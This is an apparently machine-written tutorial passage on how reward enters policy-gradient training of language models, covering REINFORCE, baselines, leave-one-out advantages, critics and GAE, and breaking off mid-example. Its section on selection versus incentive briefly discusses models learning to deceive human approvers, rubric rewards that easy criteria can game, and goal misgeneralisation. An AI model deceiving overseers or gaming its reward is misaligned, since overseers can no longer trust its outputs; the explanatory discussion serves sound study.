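# How reward enters policy-gradient training of language models

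## Language models as policies and the claim that they never see the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and using an algorithm to adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use it on language models late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. Most use policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO.

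People often say that a model trained with these algorithms "never sees the reward". The saying corrects the natural misunderstanding that the model works for reward much as an employee works for pay. But people use it to make two different claims about the mechanism, and one can be true when the other is false.

### A language model as a policy

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. In a board game, the state is the position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is choosing the next piece of text.

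Suppose the training data contain the question "What is 17 × 24?" This question is the prompt. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network then computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and, as the companion lesson *Course Prereqs* sets out, a function called softmax turns them into probabilities from which the software draws the next token:

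$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a candidate token, $z_a$ is its logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers (billions in a large model) that determine the network's output for any text.

Suppose the model has written "17 × 24 =" and the only tokens with any real chance of coming next are 408, 398 and 418, with logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The right answer, 408, is the most likely, but the model samples 398 about one time in nine. Training depends on this randomness because the algorithm needs answers of differing quality to the same question.

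The drawn token joins the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end. The complete output is a trajectory. If the model called a calculator on the way and read its result, that result belongs to the trajectory too. For an answer without tools, the probability of the whole trajectory $y$ given the prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

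$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, and its notation often includes rewards in the trajectory. The glossary *Definitions* in Lambert's book, for example, lists states, actions and rewards in turn. This convention can mislead readers because the trajectory is the trainer's record of what happened, and a reward in that record need not be a token in the text that the model reads.

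### Where the number comes from

For the multiplication question, the simplest source of reward is a checker, a program that applies a fixed rule. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented language models, describes one for mathematics. The checker cleans up the model's answer, compares it with a reference answer using the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. An answer of 408 earns 1 even if the working is nonsense. For programming tasks, the same project ran the model's code against test cases and tried both the share of tests passed and an all-or-nothing score as the reward.

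Checkers need a task with a checkable answer, which rules out most of what people ask of a chatbot. One alternative is a learned reward model, a second network that developers train on human preferences between answers to give higher numbers to the kind people prefer. Lambert compares it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning and calls it a proxy for what the developers want. Because it is a proxy, it might give a fluent solution ending in 398 nearly as high a number as one ending in 408.

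The other common alternative is a judge, usually a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. Developers often give the judge a rubric. As *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* explains, a rubric breaks the desired behaviour into separate criteria, which the judge scores and combines. A rubric for the multiplication question might assign 0.6 to the correct product, 0.3 to clear working and 0.1 to tidy notation, so a wrong answer of 398 with clear working and tidy notation would still earn 0.4. A known weakness of adding scores this way is that an easy criterion can earn as much as a harder one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies rubric rewards on clinical cases, points out that a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct triage decision, although the reminder is far easier to produce.

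A university lecture, *Reward Signals*, compares the trade-offs between sources of reward. Checkers give an exact signal and need almost no resources, but they cover a narrow range of tasks. Learned reward models and judges cover a broad range, but a reward model's signal is approximate and a judge's signal is only as good as the judge. Large projects mix these sources. *Olmo 3*, for example, used rule-based checkers alongside a judge that scored general chat between 0 and 1. The standard algorithms use the reward in the same way whatever its source. A judge may write a page of reasons for its grade, but the update uses only the number.

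### One training step

A training step has two phases, and the saying about reward rests on the line between them.

In the sampling phase, the model answers prompts. For "What is 17 × 24?" it might produce eight answers, six ending in 408 and two in 398. At each token, the network's only input is the prompt and the text written so far. No reward for the current answer exists yet, because the checker can't score it without the final number.

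In the scoring and updating phase, the checker gives each finished answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then passes the answers through the network again to compute the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of each token that the model had drawn. It also computes the gradient of each log-probability, a list with one slope per parameter that gives how fast the log-probability rises as that parameter rises. The program multiplies these gradients by the reward, then takes a gradient step, which moves every parameter a small distance according to the resulting slopes. The multiplication takes place outside the network, which receives only the text even during this second pass.

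The reward in a training step affects the parameter update but not the answers already sampled in that step. If two training runs have the same parameters and the same random draws, but one has a faulty checker that returns 0 for 408, both runs will still produce identical answers in this step. They differ only afterwards, when the update gives them different parameters.

In large projects the phases run on different machines. The system behind *Olmo 3* has a pool of "actors" that generate text and a central "learner" that updates the parameters. The larger reasoning model used 20 groups of processors for generating and 8 for training. In one representative run, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which the update took 125. The learner spent most of the remaining time waiting for answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. A commercial cloud service checked the programming tasks, so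 that slow tests would not hold up the learner.

The same system departs slightly from the textbook picture, in which one fixed policy writes each answer. Waiting for every actor to finish before changing the parameters leaves expensive hardware idle, so the team sent new parameters to the actors while they were still generating answers. This raised throughput by up to a factor of four without hurting accuracy. As a result, the first half of an answer can come from one version of the policy and the second half from a slightly later one. Rewards from earlier answers can therefore affect the model in the middle of a new answer, but only through the changed parameters, never as text. The new answer's own reward does not exist yet.

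### Selection and incentive

Two 2022 posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum widely read in AI safety, did much to spread the saying. The first, Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, describes reward as a signal that reinforces the computations that led to it, and concludes that a system trained this way will not by default make reward its main goal. The second, Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates part of that argument in plainer language. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, which reports the forum's later vote on that year's posts, ranks Turner's essay fifth and Ringer's thirty-ninth.

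Ringer begins with the explanation one might give to one's parents. You give a dog a biscuit when it sits on command, and because the dog likes biscuits, it learns to sit. In this explanation, reward is an incentive that the learner receives and comes to want. Ringer then explains that in the usual algorithms, the model takes a series of actions, a reward function rates them afterwards, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the good actions more likely next time. To show how little of this reaches the model, Ringer asks the reader to pretend that it is conscious. It would wake up without memories, act, lose consciousness, and wake up again without memories, slightly altered each time.

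In the replacement analogy, someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, they have a dog that sits on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit. Ringer advises thinking of reinforcement learning as selection and dropping the language of incentives.

The breeding story fits the timing, since scoring comes after the behaviour and changes only what exists next. It fits less well in other respects. A breeder chooses among animals that differ from birth, whereas the eight answers to the multiplication question all come from one network and differ only because tokens are drawn at random. The algorithm adjusts that network's parameters rather than eliminating rival networks, and the direction of the adjustment depends on the parameters' current values. Small steps from the current policy may never reach another policy that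 would score very well.

The biscuit story is partly right. A biscuit affects a dog by two routes. First, the dog tastes it, and can later remember it and expect another. Second, the taste sets off changes in the brain that make sitting more likely, whether or not the dog ever thinks about biscuits again. In the arithmetic example, the language model's training lacks the first route but has something like the second. The claim that a model "never sees the reward" could refer to either route.

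### The input claim and the gradient claim

The input claim is that the tokens the policy reads during sampling do not include the reward. One can test this by looking at the text that goes into the network. Ringer's story of waking without memories mainly illustrates this claim.

The gradient claim is that the reward changes the policy's parameters only as a weight that multiplies the log-probability gradients of sampled tokens. A token's log-probability gradient is the direction in parameter space that most increases the token's log-probability in its context. The claim is about the update, so testing it means reading the loss function, the formula whose gradient the trainer follows. The formula may contain other terms, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the claim covers only how the reward affects the update.

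In the mathematics training of *Olmo 3*, both claims hold. The prompt contains a problem but no score. The reward enters the loss only through the weight on each token, which starts from the answer's reward minus the average reward of the answers to the same problem. The team also used scores to filter problems before training the smaller model. It generated eight answers to each problem and removed the problems that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. Removing a problem has the same effect on the update as giving its tokens a weight of zero, so the filtering is also consistent with the gradient claim.

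The input claim can be false even when the gradient claim is true. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24? Your last answer, 398, received a reward of 0. Try again." The model's input now includes a reward as ordinary text, and the model can respond to it, perhaps by avoiding 398. If the trainer then scores the new answer and updates the parameters in the usual way, the gradient claim still holds. The reward in the prompt must belong to the earlier attempt, because the new attempt has no reward until it is finished.

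In the opposite case, the prompt stays plain, but the network gets a small output layer that predicts the reward from the text so far. If the layer predicts 0.3 and the checker returns 1, the trainer adjusts the parameters both to shrink this error and to make good tokens more likely. Lambert gives sample code in which the total loss is the policy's loss plus a multiple of the prediction loss. Lambert describes the predictor as a separate copy of the model, in which case the extra term doesn't change the policy's parameters. If the predictor and policy share parameters, however, the reward also changes the policy through the prediction error, which is not a weight on any token's log-probability gradient. The gradient claim then fails, even though the prompt contains only the question.

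Neither claim settles by definition whether a trained model pursues reward. Language models have read a great deal about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so a model could aim at a high score without any score in its input. Similarly, someone taking an exam can write every answer with the mark in mind, even if they never learn the mark. A model could also read a score in its prompt and make no use of it. Ringer is therefore too quick to write that a learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward, giving as a reason that the model does not see the reward.

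Ringer's own post allows for this. It separates two versions of the familiar worry that models trained on human approval will learn to deceive people to get more of it. In the first, people may approve of bad behaviour because they lack information, and training then reinforces that behaviour without the model having any goal. In the second, training may favour a model that does pursue an internal goal, if that goal correlates closely enough with the reward.

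Ringer's main example of how loosely reward determines a goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right. Heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Ringer finds this less puzzling under the selection view, but a trainer using biscuits as rewards would face the same ambiguity if the coin never moved. The arithmetic question is ambiguous in the same way. "Give the correct product" and "give whatever the checker accepts" earn the same reward whenever the checker works properly, so only problems where it makes a mistake could show which of them a model has learned.

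## REINFORCE and the reward as a multiplier

The gradient claim follows from a short calculation that is more than thirty years old. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of learning rules for networks whose outputs are partly random, and named it REINFORCE. In the notation for language models, the rule changes the parameters by

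$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size; $r$ is the reward; and $b$ is a baseline, a reference level that makes learning steadier. The last factor is the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. The derivation is simplest with $b = 0$.

### From expected reward to token gradients

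REINFORCE tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward the policy would earn if it answered the same prompt over and over. For a prompt $x$, this is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible answer $y$, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. If the policy answers "What is 17 × 24?" with 408 three times in four and with 398 otherwise, and the checker returns 1 for 408 and 0 for 398, then $J$ is 0.75.

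Now suppose the parameters change slightly. The checker still gives the text "408" a reward of 1, because its score depends on the text and not on the parameters that produced it. Only the probabilities change, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

No derivative of the reward function appears because the parameters affect how often the policy produces each answer but not the reward for each answer. The formula therefore holds even if the reward jumps from one answer to the next.

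Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. The trainer has to estimate the sum from a handful of sampled answers, which works only if each term contains the probability of sampling that answer. The log-derivative identity supplies the missing factor. The derivative of $\log u$ is the derivative of $u$ divided by $u$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and

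$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over answers drawn from the policy. The trainer can sample $N$ answers, multiply each answer's log-probability gradient by its reward, and take the mean.

The last step splits each answer into tokens. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the estimate becomes

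$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x,y_i)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The reward appears once, as a number that multiplies a sum of log-probability gradients. Williams pointed out that a program can build up this sum, which he called the eligibility, while the network is still running, because none of its terms depends on the reward. In the arithmetic example, a trainer could compute the direction of an answer's contribution before the checker starts, and the reward would then determine how far to move along that direction.

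Every token in an answer gets the same multiplier. If the model makes a mistake in its working but still arrives at 408, the update makes the mistake more likely too. Over many samples this partly corrects itself, because the updates to a choice that has no effect on the reward average to zero. But the averaging takes time. Williams found the version with one reward at the end of an episode especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all earlier steps.

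Williams proved that, when every parameter has the same learning rate, the average update is the learning rate times the true gradient of expected reward. Any single update can still point in the wrong direction.

### Prompt tokens and tool results

If the model uses a calculator, the probability of the trajectory is the product of the probability of the prompt, the probability of each token the policy chose, and the probability of each result the calculator returned. Lambert writes the logarithm of this product as a sum of three parts. The parts for the prompt and the calculator results do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and only the gradient terms for the policy's own tokens remain. The trainer therefore does not need to know how the calculator works or whether it sometimes fails.

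Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, use the same division when they set up REINFORCE for language models. Generated tokens are actions, while the output of a tool such as a code interpreter is text that the environment adds to the state. Code usually implements this division with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the token log-probabilities. Lambert's sample code has ones for response tokens and zeros for prompt tokens. Tool results also need zeros, because otherwise the update for a rewarded answer would train the model to predict the tool's output.

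Prompt tokens and tool results still influence the update because the policy conditions on them. The probability it gives to "408" depends on whether the calculator has just printed 408, and the gradient of that token's log-probability passes back through the network's processing of the calculator's output. The update lacks only a term that would raise or lower the probability of the prompt or the tool result itself.

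### The gradient on the logits

The effect of one sampled token is easiest to see at the logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$$

The first term has slope 1 with respect to the sampled token's logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The second term has a slope equal to minus the token's probability for each logit. With a weight $w$ in front, the gradient on the whole list of logits is

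$$\nabla_z \big[\,w \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big] = w\,(e_a - \pi)$$

where $e_a$ is a one-hot vector, with 1 in the sampled token's place and 0 everywhere else, and $\pi$ is the vector of probabilities. Williams had already derived the two-outcome case in 1992, where the update is the reward times the difference between the output and its probability, times the input.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and suppose the policy samples B and the weight is +1. Adding the gradient to the logits once, with a step size of 1, has this effect:

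| Token | Probability before | One-hot vector | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

B's probability more than doubles, and nearly all of the gain comes from A, while C and D barely change. The calculation contains no information about whether A, C or D would have been a good choice, because the policy did not sample them and the checker did not score them, so A might also have earned a reward of 1.

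With a weight of 0.5, every logit moves half as far and the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.05. With a weight of 0, nothing changes. A bad token with a reward of 0 therefore keeps its probability until an update that raises another token's probability lowers it. A negative weight would lower it directly.

We can check the derivation with the same numbers. Suppose B earns 1 and the other tokens earn 0. The policy samples B a quarter of the time, so the average gradient is a quarter of the logit changes in the table: −0.15, +0.1875, −0.025 and −0.0125. The expected reward here is the probability of B, and differentiating that probability directly gives the same four numbers.

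In practice, training adjusts the model's parameters rather than adjusting logits directly. For the matrix that produces the logits, *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient as $w\,(e_a - \pi)\,h^\top$, where $h$ is the list of activations fed into that last layer. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output backwards, carries the difference $e_a - \pi$ into the earlier layers. Because all contexts share these parameters, making B more likely in this context also shifts probabilities in others. Real steps are also far smaller than the one in the table. Deng and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters with a learning rate of one millionth, and in the later stage of training an update changed the probabilities of more than 99% of tokens by less than 0.06.

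### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the log-probability of each token in them. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the fine-tuning gradient with the policy gradient. Both contain the gradient of an answer's log-probability. In REINFORCE, the policy generates the answer and the reward multiplies this gradient, while in fine-tuning the answer comes from a dataset and there is no reward multiplier. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers as a policy-gradient method in which the teacher generates the samples and every sample has a weight of 1.

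When rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE moves the parameters in the same direction as fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, as Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. In the multiplication example, six of the eight answers are right. The two wrong answers contribute zero, so REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the six right ones and divides by eight. Fine-tuning on the six adds up the same gradients but divides by six. The REINFORCE step is therefore three quarters as long, and changing the learning rate would remove the difference.

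A reward of this kind is therefore a filter on training data. In the same paper, Corrêa and colleagues had a model of 4 billion parameters attempt 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, such as rearranging stacked blocks, kept the valid solutions and fine-tuned the model on them. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many problems in two domains and five times as many in the third. On the blocks problems, the number solved rose from 52 to 154 with filtering but only to 79 without it, even though the unfiltered run trained on 4,017 solutions in its last round and the filtered run on 356.

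The experiment differs slightly from textbook REINFORCE. The team also kept valid solutions from earlier rounds, and a second proof covers this case by adding a term that corrects for where those solutions came from. When several valid solutions to one problem were available, they kept the one with the shortest plan, so the effective reward favoured short plans as well as correct ones. Corrêa and colleagues worry about the same kind of selection on a larger scale. If people post mainly the AI outputs that worked for them, and developers train the next model on text from the web, those choices act as an implicit reward function.

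The two methods are identical only for a single step on fresh samples. Further fine-tuning on the same six answers keeps raising their probability, whereas REINFORCE samples new answers from the updated policy. A solution approach that has become more common will appear more often in the next batch and be reinforced more often, while one that no longer appears gets no further reinforcement.

The source of the answers matters even more when the model would rarely have produced them. In the four-token example, a demonstration that uses D changes the logits by −0.60, −0.25, −0.10 and +0.95 every time the trainer shows it. REINFORCE can reward D only when the policy samples it, which happens one time in twenty, so the average change is a twentieth as large. *GFT* (2026) expresses this difference by rewriting supervised fine-tuning as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration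 exactly, divided by the probability of doing so. If the model would write the demonstration once in a million attempts, the division turns that reward into a multiplier of a million. Actual REINFORCE has no such factor, so unlike supervised fine-tuning, it can hardly teach an answer that the policy almost never gives.

The methods also differ in the weights they allow. Fine-tuning on successes ignores the two answers of 398, whereas a policy-gradient method with a baseline can give them negative weights. A baseline also reduces the weight on successes that the model already achieves reliably. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises ordinary fine-tuning for giving mastered and unsolved examples the same coefficient, and subtracts the model's current chance of success to correct this. The criticism is fair for the coefficient but less so for the whole update, because mastered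 tokens have little effect even with a weight of 1. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01.

### Gradients taken through the reward

Another way to train on a reward is to use its slope. Suppose a model outputs a number $x$ and has just produced 2. The reward functions $x^2$ and $8 - x^2$ both give a reward of 4, but a larger number would get a higher reward under the first and a lower reward under the second. REINFORCE makes the same update in both cases because it receives only the 4. Its updates can differ only when it samples other numbers, which get different rewards under the two functions. A method that differentiates the reward function gets a slope of +4 in the first case and −4 in the second, so one sample is enough to determine which way to move $x$.

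Developers of image generators have used this method. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, and the result of each step is a smooth function of the result before it. If the reward comes from a neural network that scores images, one can compute how the score would change with every pixel and trace that back through the steps to the diffusion model's parameters. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this through the whole sampling process and got better results than with reinforcement learning on a variety of rewards. They also describe a version that needs less compute because it goes back through only the last few steps.

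The gradient claim is false for a model trained this way, because the reward enters the update through its derivatives. Two scoring networks could agree on the score of every sampled image and still produce different updates. In REINFORCE, replacing the reward model with a list of its scores for the sampled answers would not change the update.

Using the reward's slope requires a differentiable reward model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) finds this approach much faster than PPO when such a model already exists. But when feedback comes from something like a physical simulation, developers must first train a differentiable approximation, even if the simulation's own scores are accurate. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) adds that optimising a reward model directly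 can be risky when the model is imperfect. Slopes increase this risk in one respect, because they point straight towards whatever raises the score, including the reward model's mistakes.

For language models, the main obstacle to passing a slope back from the reward is the random draw of each token. Williams considered when one can pass a slope back through a random choice. It works for a number drawn from a normal distribution, because one can write the number as $\mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is random noise that does not depend on the parameters. Raising $\mu$ slightly then raises the output by the same amount. It fails in general for a choice between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is 1 with probability $p$ and the reward is the square of the output. The expected reward is $p$, so its slope with respect to $p$ is 1. But the slope of the reward with respect to the output averages $2p$, which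 is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.25. Likewise, there is no token between "408" and "398", so a small change in the logits either leaves the drawn token unchanged or replaces it with a different one.

Researchers get around this with approximations. *Categorical Policies* (2025) describes two of them for continuous control tasks. The straight-through estimator makes a hard choice when generating, but computes gradients as if it had used the smooth probabilities instead. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise to the logits and applies softmax at an adjustable temperature, which produces a blend of options. A low temperature makes the blend close to a single choice.

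*SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies Gumbel-softmax to language models so that they reason in weighted mixtures of tokens. This lets gradients pass through the sampling step, but the reward's gradient can reach the policy only if the reward function is also differentiable. *SofT-GRPO* trains with verifiable rewards, and a checker that returns 1 or 0 has no useful gradient.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

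Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that ordinary policy-gradient training of language models has more in common with these slope-based methods than it seems. They ask why algorithms such as GRPO work well on long answers without a critic (a learned prediction of the reward still to come), when reinforcement learning theory suggests they should struggle to identify which tokens deserve credit. Their answer is that backpropagation already carries a signal resembling a value gradient, the rate at which expected future reward changes as the model's internal state changes.

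The argument first replaces token sampling with a smooth process, in which an action is a number plus random noise. There, as in the bell-curve case, the REINFORCE update and the slope-based update agree on average. The second part concerns real transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When a transformer predicts a token, a mechanism called attention reads internal activations from earlier positions. The gradient for a late token therefore flows back into the processing of earlier ones. Asadulaev and colleagues write the resulting signal at position $t$ as

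$$\hat\lambda_t = \hat A_t\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\partial h_t} + J_{t+1 \leftarrow t}^{\top}\,\hat\lambda_{t+1}$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the weight on the token, $h_t$ stands for the activations at that position, and $J$ describes how activations at the next position respond to them through attention. The equation has the same shape as the one for exact slopes in the smooth case. It is best read as a sketch, though. The paper defines $h_t$ as the activations of the final layer, which in a standard transformer feed only the logits at their own position. Attention reads from the layers below, so any such signal has to travel through those.

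The hypothesis does not contradict the gradient claim. The reward enters the equation only through $\hat A_t$, a fixed number that multiplies the gradient of a log-probability. Computing that gradient involves backpropagating through attention, along paths that would be the same if $\hat A_t$ were random. Two reward functions that gave the same scores to the same answers would produce identical gradients, even if the functions had different derivatives. The hypothesis is about what these weighted gradients add up to on average.

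It is less certain whether they add up to something close to a value gradient. The signal leaves out how a change in activations leads to a different token and so to a different continuation. Asadulaev and colleagues show that the missing part is small when entropy is low, that is, when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token. But there is little choice for reinforcement learning to influence at such tokens. Deng and colleagues found that, in the later stage of training, the updates with the most effect fell mainly on high-entropy tokens, where the bound is loosest. The proof also carries over the agreement on average from the smooth case, even though a language model draws a token from a vocabulary instead of adding noise to a number.

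In a small supporting experiment, the team took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of a model with 1 billion parameters and trained each with GRPO to copy a label, A, B, C or D, from its prompt. They used the probability of the correct label as the reward so that they could measure its true slope, but treated the reward as a plain number when computing the GRPO signal. A score combining the strength of the signal with the room left for improvement had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gain from training. This is moderate evidence that the score can help pick a checkpoint. It is weaker evidence about credit assignment over long answers, because the task depends on a single answer token, and the correlation does not separate the effect of the value-like signal from that of the room for improvement.

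## Baselines, value functions and advantages

Williams's update multiplies each log-probability gradient by $r-b$, the reward minus a baseline. The derivation above set $b$ to zero. Subtracting a suitable baseline lets updates lower the probabilities of sampled tokens as well as raise them, and usually makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The difference $r-b$ is called the advantage, and most current methods use it to weight the gradient.

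### Why the average update stays the same

Take one position in an answer, with text so far $s$, and let $b(s)$ be any number that does not depend on the token the policy is about to draw. Subtracting $b(s)$ from the reward removes this term from the expected gradient:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

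The first step uses the log-derivative identity in reverse. The rest follows because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. In the four-token example, a baseline of 1 contributes −0.75 to the gradient for B's logit when the policy samples B, which happens a quarter of the time, and +0.25 otherwise, so its average contribution is zero.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves for whole trajectories that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline may depend on everything before the current action, so each token can have its own. It may also use information hidden from the policy. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that it is sufficient for this information to be independent of the current token, given the text so far. A fixed reference solution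 meets this condition, but the answer's own reward does not, and using that reward as the baseline would make every weight zero.

### Noise and the sign of the weight

Suppose a reward model gives the answer 408 a score of 10 and the answer 398 a score of 9, and the policy chooses each half the time. Without a baseline, sampling 408 moves the logit of 408 by +5, and sampling 398 moves it by −4.5. The average is +0.25, but it takes many samples to estimate this small difference between two large numbers. Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 changes the scores to +0.5 and −0.5, so either sample moves the logit of 408 by +0.25.

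The baseline also determines whether a reward raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens. Under the rubric described earlier, an answer with the correct product but muddled working and untidy notation earns 0.6. Its tokens get a weight of +0.2 if the baseline is 0.4 and −0.2 if the baseline is 0.8. For token B in the four-token example, one step of size 1 would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.30 in the first case and lower it to 0.21 in the second, even though the reward, the text and the log-probability gradient are the same in both.

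The usual baseline is the expected reward, which makes better-than-average choices more likely and worse ones less likely. Schulman and colleagues write that weighting by the difference between the reward and this baseline gives almost the lowest possible variance. This is a good rule of thumb, but it can sometimes increase the variance. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer, 408, three times in four, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting 0.75 then makes the variance four times as large as with no baseline, because the rare wrong answer has a large gradient and now gets a large weight too. The best constant baseline here is 0.25.

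### The leave-one-out baseline

The simplest estimate of expected reward is a running average over all of training. It is cheap, but it is the same for every prompt, so even a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can look good. A leave-one-out baseline instead compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this method, called RLOO, to training language models on human preferences. For $K$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

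$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

In the multiplication example, six of eight answers are right. Each right answer has a baseline of 5/7 and an advantage of about +0.29. Each wrong one has a baseline of 6/7 and an advantage of about −0.86. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

Leaving an answer's own reward out of the baseline keeps the baseline independent of that answer's tokens. Including it, as GRPO does before normalising further, only multiplies every advantage by $(K-1)/K$. The six right answers would then get advantages of +0.25 and the two wrong ones −0.75. Petrenko and colleagues call RLOO one of the most popular advantage estimates for language models.

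Larger groups give a more accurate baseline, but the gains soon diminish. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that when a model solves a problem half the time, going from 8 to 16 answers reduces the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13. If the number of answers per batch is fixed, doubling the group size also halves the number of different problems in the batch.

### Learned value functions

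A leave-one-out baseline estimates the expected reward once, at the start of an answer, and uses that estimate for every token. A value function makes a new estimate at each token, given the text so far. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward at a token is the probability that the policy will finish the answer correctly from there.

In the standard PPO setup for language models, the value function (or critic) is a separate network. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, describe how developers usually build one: they copy the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that produces logits with one that produces a single number. Training then reduces the squared error

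$$\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

averaged over the tokens of many answers, where $\phi$ are the critic's own parameters. Every position in a successful answer has the target 1, and every position in a failed answer has the target 0. If the same opening leads to success half the time, the prediction with the smallest average error is 0.5.

A separate critic keeps this prediction error out of the policy's update, but it takes a lot of memory and is one more model to coordinate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists four models that PPO has to coordinate: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a reference copy that limits drift. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes.

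### Generalised advantage estimation

With a critic, there are two obvious ways to judge a token. One compares the final reward with the value predicted before the token. The other compares the predicted values just before and just after it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated robots, blends the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, set it out for a language model with one reward $R$ at the end. If $V_t$ is the value predicted just before token $t$ of $T$, then

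$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad \delta_T = R - V_T$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. With $\gamma = 1$, each $\delta$ is the change in predicted value from one token to the next, except at the last token, where the actual reward replaces the next prediction. The advantage estimate is the sum of these changes from token $t$ onward, or $R - V_t$, when $\lambda = 1$, and only the token's own change, $\delta_t$, when $\lambda = 0$.

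Suppose a four-token answer earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 before each token in turn. The last column of the table uses a leave-one-out baseline of 0.5, which gives every token the same weight.

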